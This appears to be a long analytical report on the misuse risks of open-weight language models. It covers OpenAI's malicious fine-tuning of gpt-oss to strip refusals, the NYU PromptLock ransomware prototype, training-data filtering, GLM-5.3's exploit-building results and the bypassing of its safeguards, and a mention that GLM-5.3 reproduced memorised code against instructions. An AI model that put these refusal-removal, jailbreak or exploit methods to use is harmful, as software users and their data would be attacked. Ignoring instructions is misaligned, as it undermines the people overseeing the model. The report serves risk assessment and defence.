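### How OpenAI played the attacker

Developers of open-weight models had mostly tested how often the finished model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and their OpenAI colleagues (2025) point out that this measures only the published version, which an attacker can change. They therefore imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, who could collect specialized data but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

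The researchers then did what such an attacker might do, using OpenAI's own training methods. Further training brought the refusal rate close to zero without making the model less capable. They also trained two versions that OpenAI did not release, one to be as good as possible at biology and the other at hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web and to answer questions that OpenAI had partly developed with outside experts. They also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early experiments showed that it was weakest there. They trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions, where players break into deliberately vulnerable software.

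The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's threshold for dangerous ability, which the company calls "High," and with models that attackers could already use. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The comparison models were three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had placed below High. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model.

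### What the tests found

| Test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | About equal | Better (experts: about 20%) |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Worse than their consensus answers (80%) |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse (54%) |
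| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Better | Worse than strong experts (36.4%) |
| Professional hacking puzzles | About 3 points worse | Not compared | No measurement |
| Break-ins on simulated networks | Equal, at zero without hints | Not compared | No measurement |

In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them, while the modified model beat the experts. The modified model did worse at working out why an experiment had failed, a skill that may matter more to a novice in a laboratory than written knowledge.

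The one-point lead over o3 means little, because in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers a slightly different version of the model, o3 comes first on that test too. In four further tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did on average about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

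Training for hacking hardly helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would still solve 75% of the professional puzzles given 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for vulnerabilities, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

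OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The researchers also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They expected the release to add slightly to the biological capability that was openly available, and these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

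### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organization METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft, unpublished details of the training and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

The review led OpenAI to improve the test, for example by adding training on faulty lab procedures and a new set of procedures that the model could not have found online. OpenAI rejected a request to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best one, because it had tried this on some tasks and expected little further gain from doing it on all of them. The reviewers assessed the method, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

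### How well the conclusion holds up

SecureBio used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the strongest open-weight model available, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. While OpenAI was still comparing the models, other companies brought out Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which OpenAI found to be competitive with gpt-oss in biology. The release of gpt-oss came to look like a smaller step partly because those two models were released before it.

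This reasoning can go wrong when many developers use it in turn. Suppose each one releases a model three points better than the best one available. Each can truthfully report that its release adds little, but after ten releases attackers have a model that is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk. OpenAI did so, since its High threshold stays the same whatever competitors release. The objection therefore undermines only OpenAI's argument about marginal risk. Its argument that the model falls below the High threshold depends on whether OpenAI put the threshold in the right place and whether its tests can detect when a model crosses it.

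OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so gpt-oss may have added even less than the tests suggest. A fine-tuned Kimi K2 might have matched or beaten the fine-tuned gpt-oss. In that case, the models already in circulation were also more dangerous than anyone had measured.

A failed attempt to make a model dangerous doesn't prove that nobody else can. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the computer scientist David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings of their attempt, including small training sets and hacking puzzles that contained no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers also have much more time. The weights of gpt-oss will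 stay the same, but fine-tuning methods and the software people build around such models keep improving.

Still, OpenAI had better training software than nearly any criminal group and knew the model better than anyone, so its test is decent evidence about what attackers could do with gpt-oss in the first year or so after release. The test is much weaker evidence about later years, though by then an attacker with enough money will usually prefer a newer, stronger open-weight model.

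### Fraud and spam

OpenAI limited the test to biology and hacking because it wanted to know how bad misuse could get in areas where severe harm was possible. It did not train a version to be as good as possible at fraud or spam, although malicious actors had used earlier open-weight models for both.

OpenAI did test whether the released models refused requests involving more ordinary harms. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about nonviolent crime, gpt-oss-120b gave an acceptable answer 69% of the time, compared with 66% for OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini. But these tests left the model's refusals intact, which is the flaw Wallace and colleagues identified in other developers' tests.

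Leaving fraud out was defensible. Small open-weight models could already write usable phishing emails, so a version of gpt-oss trained to write better ones would have changed little.

This defense holds when misuse depends on a model's skill, but not when it depends on cost and convenience. Someone who sends a million messages cares about what each one costs and whether a provider might close the account, and a free model on a home computer helps with both. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only test scores and that other factors, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune, could matter. A test for fraud could have compared the cost of generating 10,000 personalized messages with gpt-oss and with the models already available, and it would have been far cheaper than the biology test.

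### PromptLock

On August 26, 2025, three weeks after the release, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered "the first known AI-powered ransomware," in a post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. ESET named the program PromptLock and said it used gpt-oss-20b to write parts of the attack as it ran. This looked like another case of criminals adopting a new model within weeks.

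PromptLock turned out to be an experiment at New York University (NYU). *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that the team built to test whether language models could run a whole ransomware attack, and to help defenders recognize one. During final testing, the team uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious software. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they did not clearly mark it as academic work, and it did not function outside the laboratory. ESET found it on VirusTotal without knowing who had made it.

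In the body of its report, ESET (2025) wrote that nobody had seen PromptLock in actual attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. But ESET (2025) used a bolder headline for its August 27 press release, announcing "the first AI-powered ransomware" and leaving "proof of concept" for further down.

News coverage then dropped more of the qualification. In *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed a discovery "in the wild," which usually means criminals are using something against real targets. iTnews wrote that ESET had attributed the files to malicious actors, which goes beyond ESET's published assessment. Md Raz, the lead author of the NYU paper, told CyberScoop that this presentation had helped the story spread. He also thought the early attention was good because defenders started discussing the threat.

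NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says the correction came two days after the announcement, while ESET dates the update to its report to September 3, eight days after its first post. ESET still described PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if the term covers prototypes. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) lists the case as a hazard because it caused no harm. The OECD's monitor had earlier recorded forum claims about HexStrike AI as real break-ins.

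PromptLock still matters as a demonstration, because Raz and colleagues found that open-weight models could write working parts of ransomware. One complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which iTnews says would cost about $0.70 from a commercial provider. This is consistent with OpenAI's results, since the hardest of OpenAI's tests required a model to work its way through a network, while PromptLock dealt with the files on a computer where it was already running. A model can be well below OpenAI's High threshold and still help a criminal who has gained access by other means. If criminals had built PromptLock, OpenAI could not have cut them off by banning an account, because open-weight models can be used without one.

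### Misuse and downloads since then

Attackers have since used similar software. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* describes Google's finding that malicious programs in actual use now call language models while they run. It does not link these programs to gpt-oss.

PromptLock remains the best-known case involving gpt-oss, and it had no victims. This is only weak reassurance, because OpenAI can't see private use of the model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group that used ChatGPT to improve phishing software that it wanted to run on a DeepSeek model. OpenAI could see the work the group did in ChatGPT, but it would have seen none of it if the group had used gpt-oss throughout.

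Many people use the models. In spring 2026 the download page for gpt-oss-20b showed about 7.4 million downloads in the previous month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page, for the larger model, showed about 3.6 million in September 2025. Automated systems made some of these downloads.

The worst-case test covered only gpt-oss-120b, on the reasonable assumption that the smaller model would be less dangerous. That assumption holds for biology and advanced hacking. For spam, fraud or ransomware, the smaller model may well be the greater concern, because it can do much of the work and far more people can run it.

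### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

OpenAI had also tried to keep some knowledge out of gpt-oss. It filtered harmful material from the training data, especially on biological weapons, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Halving the datasets seems to have made no difference, since o4-mini, trained without this cut, was about as good at biology as gpt-oss. This is unsurprising, because a fact that appears in 100 documents will still appear in about 50 after half are removed.

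In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed such material much more thoroughly. They were from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, which had published GPT-J. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered data.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of terms typical of texts on dangerous biology. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a final stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored harmless ones, so the filter removed only 5% of that stage's documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

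The researchers then tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

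The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards of that kind. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid safeguards added after training, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

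This difference arises because a model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge in its weights, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. A filtered model has to learn the subject, which takes many more examples.

Running 10,000 steps takes little compute. One attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, which costs roughly $140 at $4 per card per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede this and think the real obstacle is collecting good training material. The dataset and tests they used had cost another group more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. That would stop most people, but as with other modified models, only one group has to gather the material and publish the result.

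### What filtering cost, and where it failed

The filtered models did as well as the others on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of harmless knowledge because these subjects overlap with what they filtered, so the tests don't show how much a vaccine researcher would lose by using a filtered model. The strict filter also removed many harmless documents, and O'Brien and colleagues caution that this could have effects that standard tests miss.

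Filtering failed when somebody supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific summary containing the answer to each question, and the models used it well. A person could supply the information by connecting a model to a search engine. The researchers argue that anyone who can search for the information could also read it without the model, which may therefore add little. That is fair for a single fact, but a model could still save a novice a lot of work by combining many sources.

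Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous biology texts, stopped the model from using the summaries. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. This did not clearly help and often improved the models' scores.

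### Why this would not stop spam

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for general tendencies. Almost any text can teach a model to be rude, while working out how a particular virus mutates requires text on related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss two other studies in which researchers filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones.

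Persuasive writing is even harder to remove, because a model can learn the same skill from polite letters and advertisements as from phishing emails. Programming falls in between. Detailed instructions for exploiting a vulnerability are fairly rare, and a filter could find many of them. But bug reports and software manuals also explain how programs fail, and a model needs this knowledge to fix code. Stability AI had the same difficulty when it filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

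Even within science, Casper and colleagues find that filtering a niche topic out of training data gives little lasting protection, perhaps because the gap is small enough for a model to fill from related material.

### Results from 2026

Researchers have since tried filtering on models that work with proteins instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with 35 million to 3 billion weights, trained without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. This is encouraging, because Casper and colleagues were unsure whether larger models would need increasingly extensive filtering. But viral proteins are an easy case, because biologists already know which proteins come from viruses, while nobody has labeled the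 internet's text in this way.

Experts now recommend both of the 2025 approaches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists filtering as one way to make open-weight models safer, and advises that any worst-case assessment of such a model examine what it can do after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI's assessment did. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defenses available but advise developers not to rely on it alone, partly because researchers still don't know which training material produces which abilities.

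The two approaches also happen at different stages. A developer must decide what to filter before training begins, when nobody knows how capable the model will be. A worst-case test comes after training, and if it goes badly, the developer has to train the model again, keep it hosted or give up on releasing it.

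## GLM-5.3, held back for two weeks and then published

OpenAI published gpt-oss after trying and failing to make it dangerous. A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, was worried about the hacking ability of its language model GLM-5.3, even though it had not tried to make the model dangerous. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, withheld the weights for two weeks and published them on August 28.

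### A security model that improved too quickly

Z.ai writes on its download page for *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded the later stages of training. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments.

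GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, so all of the improvement came from further training. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On a larger test with 869 tasks and a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

By contrast, gpt-oss hardly improved when OpenAI's researchers trained it for hacking. Z.ai's result means that a group with its skill and computing power could have trained GLM-5.2, which people could already download in June, into a much better hacking model. Some governments have those resources, though few criminals do. A worst-case test like OpenAI's might have revealed GLM-5.2's potential for hacking before the weights were published.

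GLM-5.3 stood out from other open-weight models much less at finding vulnerabilities than at building exploits. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, marginally ahead of the best American models in Z.ai's comparison. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3%, and even GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%. At building exploits, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Anthropic's hosted Fable 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench.

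### What the two weeks were for

During the delay, Z.ai tested the model, strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks.

Trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the weights. Two weeks of work on the other safeguards could make Z.ai's own service safer, but not copies run elsewhere.

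The security partners had the capability before attackers had a comparable one, but only briefly. If a partner found a serious vulnerability on the first day, the software's developer had 14 days to write a patch, test it and get it to users. That may be enough for a web browser that updates itself, but many organizations install patches only once a month.

Z.ai's main evidence of a defensive benefit was a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of them were of medium to high severity and that some were about 40 years old. Axios instead describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. Axios also attributes the total to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so earlier versions may have found some of the vulnerabilities.

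These are counts of vulnerabilities found, and users are safer only after someone fixes them. Z.ai found them by running the models itself, before it published GLM-5.3's weights. The ledger is therefore good evidence that the model can help defenders, but it does little to support publishing the weights. The same is true of Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, because Z.ai could have made that offer with a hosted model.

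Z.ai defended publication by arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. An incident at Hugging Face gives this some support. Hugging Face wanted to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A defender examining an attack sends requests that look a lot like an attacker's, and no provider can refuse them when the model's weights are open.

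Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT License, the license Microsoft had used for VibeVoice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require of organizations before using the models most capable of building exploits.

### Outside tests

Five organizations outside Z.ai reported tests of the model's hacking ability between September and the end of October. They were the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, the security firm Irregular, the research group Epoch AI and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

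| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 17 | Exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities, best of three attempts | About 9.8 of 16 points | Not the same test conditions as others |
| Anthropic, September 29 | Complete exploits for known vulnerabilities | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic, September 29 | Full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
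| Irregular, late October | Attacks in several stages on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a different set |
| Epoch AI, October 29 | Firefox exploits made from published repairs | 6 of 6 versions | Chrome: no success |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October 30 | Exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities, one attempt each | 8.34 of 16 points | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22 points |

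CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap is six to seven months on Epoch AI's index.

Anthropic's comparison attracted the most attention because it involved Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had led the company to keep it from the public since April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures for both tests. The first used ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks concern known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. With 410 attempts, the difference between 50 successes and 56 could easily be due to chance. In the second test,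 both models succeeded so rarely that the comparison is even less exact, but GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model had not succeeded at all.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that Z.ai's release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but acknowledge that defenders can use the model too.

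Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells competing models, and evidence that a rival published a dangerous one supports its decision to withhold its own. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes substantial commercial interests on both sides of the wider dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors caution. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants more open American models, and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run them.

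The other tests mostly support Anthropic's conclusions. The model never refused when Irregular's researchers asked it to carry out attacks. In July, CAISI (2026) had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits. The Japanese institute, which does not sell models, ranked GLM-5.3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

### A test that almost missed the ability

In the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 of 16 points, below GLM-5.2's 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The testers found in the records that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings in the software that passed tasks and results to the model, its average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2's average rose only to 3.37 under the same conditions.

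If the institute had published the first result, it would have described one of the world's most capable hacking models as nearly harmless. A developer who tests a model before release can make the same mistake, and with an open-weight model, a correction after release would come too late.

Such assessments also go out of date quickly. On October 2, the institute had reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That report was about GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had by then been available for five weeks.

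In the corrected test, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight of the 41 tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. At the highest level, an exploit controls what the attacked program does next. The testers confirmed this by running the submitted code rather than relying on the model's explanation. The 41 tasks cost about $680 in total.

But the institute tested exploits against V8 alone. A complete browser has further protections that keep an attacker who controls V8 from reaching the rest of the computer. All the vulnerabilities were also public, so the model may have seen analyses of them, or even working exploits, during training.

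Irregular found evidence that memory matters in a related test, in which models had to find vulnerabilities that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 recalled the original code from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and could then compare it with the altered version. In some runs this gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. Hosted models do this too, so it doesn't make GLM-5.3 look worse than its rivals, but it suggests that all of them are less able to find unknown vulnerabilities than such scores imply. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

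Irregular's 13 attack scenarios depended less on memory. They drew on real incidents and required the model to move between computers, recover from mistakes and retrieve specific data. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. That standard is generous, because each failed attempt on a real network gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

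### Firefox exploits from published repairs

Epoch AI's experiment came closest to a real attack. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before shipping them to users, and attackers can study them in the meantime. Mozilla describes the fixes as ordinary improvements so that they don't stand out.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox and the information that was public on the day of its release. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Its fastest success took about 12 hours. A visitor would only have needed to open the page, and an attacker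 could have stolen saved passwords in the same way.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total because its staff first had to build a realistic test environment and try out their approach. That is more than $16,000 for each of six versions. The staff wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker could not easily have paid for the preparation or known how to do it. A well-funded group could, and a seventh exploit would then cost it only about $1,000 more.

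The attacks on the most recent versions also needed an unpublished vulnerability. The model found it again in every attempt, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. Epoch AI expected the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder but had not established whether they would still work.

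Similar attempts against Chrome used about $100,000 of computing and failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.ai, and no provider's safeguards intervened. A hosted open-weight model can be monitored like any other hosted model, so Z.ai could have noticed this work on its own computers. The researchers had truthfully described the task as a security exercise. Blocking such requests would also have blocked many honest testers, but a provider could have asked users to identify themselves.

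Epoch AI recommends keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, but a week is still much longer than 12 hours. Epoch AI is more worried about home routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

### Copies without refusals

People began changing GLM-5.3 almost as soon as they could download it. By September 6, nine days after publication, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of the full model and listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Most of these versions were made to fit the model on cheaper hardware and had nothing to do with removing safeguards.

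Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, in late August. According to *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026), copies with the refusals removed were available on Hugging Face within about a week. The maker of one copy reported that the copy no longer refused any request in a standard test covering subjects such as cybercrime, disinformation and biological weapons. This is one of the fastest modifications among the cases since 2019, but it does not show that anyone has misused the model.

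Vonk estimates that removing the refusals from the full model costs about $1,200. As noted in the risk framework that Z.ai had helped write, only one group has to pay this.

The modified copies probably add little for hacking, though, because Irregular and Epoch AI both used the unmodified GLM-5.3 and met no refusals. The copies matter more for requests that the original refuses, such as questions about building bombs.

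Hardware limits misuse more than refusals do. The full model's 753 billion weights take up about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each, nearly 50 times what gpt-oss-20b needs. The smaller version runs on equipment costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000, which is a lot for a teenager but very little for a profitable criminal group. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute also mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems.

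### A month without a visible disaster

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects* and generally defends open models, argued on October 6 that the warnings had been exaggerated. His central observation, as summarized in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), was that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

In April, people had described Mythos Preview as a kind of weapon that would cause enormous damage in the wrong hands. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had now reached a similar level and anyone could download it, yet little seemed to have changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine." He expected that there would have been more incidents, but that they would have accelerated an existing trend. He also thought that those who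 warned about open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

That last point is fair, because a warning with no date for the expected harm can't be disproved by waiting. But a month is a short test. Criminals took about two years to sell a chatbot based on GPT-J, and the first public report of an attack often comes months after the break-in. If a group had run GLM-5.3 on its own computers in September, the public would probably have seen no sign of it by October 6.

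The calm in September is even weaker evidence that the same release would have been harmless in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. An attacker with an equally capable model in April would have had more unrepaired software to attack. How much safer everyone became in those five months depends on how many of the vulnerabilities were repaired.

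Before GLM-5.3 existed, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that people were worrying about the wrong thing. He describes a criminal economy of specialists who sell access to networks, move payments and trade in attack tools. In his view, no single task limits this economy, so a model that builds brilliant exploits would not transform it. An assistant that helps with every stage of a break-in might transform it, and an open-weight model can provide that help without a provider watching. If Saxe is right, the harm would look like a gradual rise in ordinary crime and would be very hard to attribute to any release.

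### The vulnerabilities of October

Two weeks after Lambert's article, a wave of critical vulnerabilities became public, and people started calling the month "Black October." The most serious were two flaws in PHP, the software that runs most websites. One of them let an attacker take over a site's server.

This resembled the predicted disaster only at first sight. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups of researchers had found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's hosted model. They were trying to get the flaws repaired and had agreed to keep them secret until October 21, when the repair was due. A security company then found the same problem independently on the evening it first heard that something was wrong with PHP. It had given a leading model little more than a request to look for bad vulnerabilities.

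Attackers also found the flaw in PHP. Amazon reported that someone had been exploiting it since October 17, four days before the planned disclosure. They may have found it with an open-weight model, with a hosted one or without AI, since the bug was 14 years old and someone had noticed it in 2024 without considering it important. The flaw also became public more than six hours early, and several sites went offline until they could install the fix.

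The wave of vulnerabilities therefore shows that AI has made serious flaws much easier to find, but it does not show that anyone misused GLM-5.3. Researchers would still have found these flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol even if Z.ai had never published the model. Models also helped with the defense. After the Internet Archive, a digital library, came under attack, it used Claude to repair its older versions of PHP and models on its own computers to simulate attacks before it went back online.

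Mowshowitz compares the episode to the year 2000 computer problem, which did little damage because people had worked hard to prevent it. This is also a reply to Lambert, because if defenders narrowly avert a disaster, the small amount of damage is weak evidence of how dangerous the situation was. The comparison's weakness is that one can make the same argument about a danger that never existed.

### Lambert's second thoughts

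On October 30, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it," and noted that he is not a security expert. He expected an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works, and he now doubted that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a new era of instability.

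Some critics had told him that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. He answered with examples from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, while Anthropic had written more cautiously that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe." Anthropic's prediction is much harder to refute than Wiblin's, and much of the disagreement comes from people confusing the two kinds of claim.

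Lambert still had one substantial point, which was that several things have to go right for an attacker before a capability causes harm. He used Epoch AI's Firefox exploit as an example. An attacker still has to get people to visit the web page and then profit from the stolen files. Criminals have long experience with both, so these steps slow attacks more than they prevent them. But they help explain why a model can do alarming things in a test for weeks before anyone sees a difference outside it.

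### DeepSeek models in real attacks

There is much better evidence that attackers used models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Its models were used in the ARTEX attacks that the FBI and CrowdStrike investigated, including the campaign in which the espionage group Vapor Panda broke into at least nine organizations. Investigators confirmed both the break-ins and the use of a model.

These cases are still imperfect evidence about open weights, because the attackers may have used a hosted service instead of running the weights privately. They were drawn to DeepSeek by its low prices and weak refusals, which are just as attractive in a hosted model, where the provider could have noticed the misuse. If most of these attackers used a hosted service, better monitoring by the provider would have done more to stop them than withholding the weights.

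CAISI rated GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking, yet the users of ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek, which is cheaper. Some of them had started before GLM-5.3 was available, and others may have switched since. But a cheap model of middling ability seems to have been good enough for breaking into neglected systems through known vulnerabilities. This supports Saxe's view that the most capable model does not necessarily do the most damage.

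Attackers were already using openly available AI before August 28. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, according to Axios. The attack happened before GLM-5.3's weights were published, so the weights cannot have contributed to it.

CrowdStrike could identify Vapor Panda's models only because it recovered the agents' records from the group's server. Similar records from another attacker may show that GLM-5.3 caused harm. Z.ai could then ban the attacker from its own service and train a more cautious successor, but the published weights would keep working.

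## Claude Mythos Preview, given to defenders first

Z.ai gave its security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else. Four months earlier, Anthropic had tried the same idea on a much larger scale, with no plan to publish the model afterward. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations that would use it to secure software.

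Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have similar models and that some would release them without adequate safeguards. If defenders had such a model first, they could use the head start to repair flaws before attackers found them.

### Who got access, and on what terms

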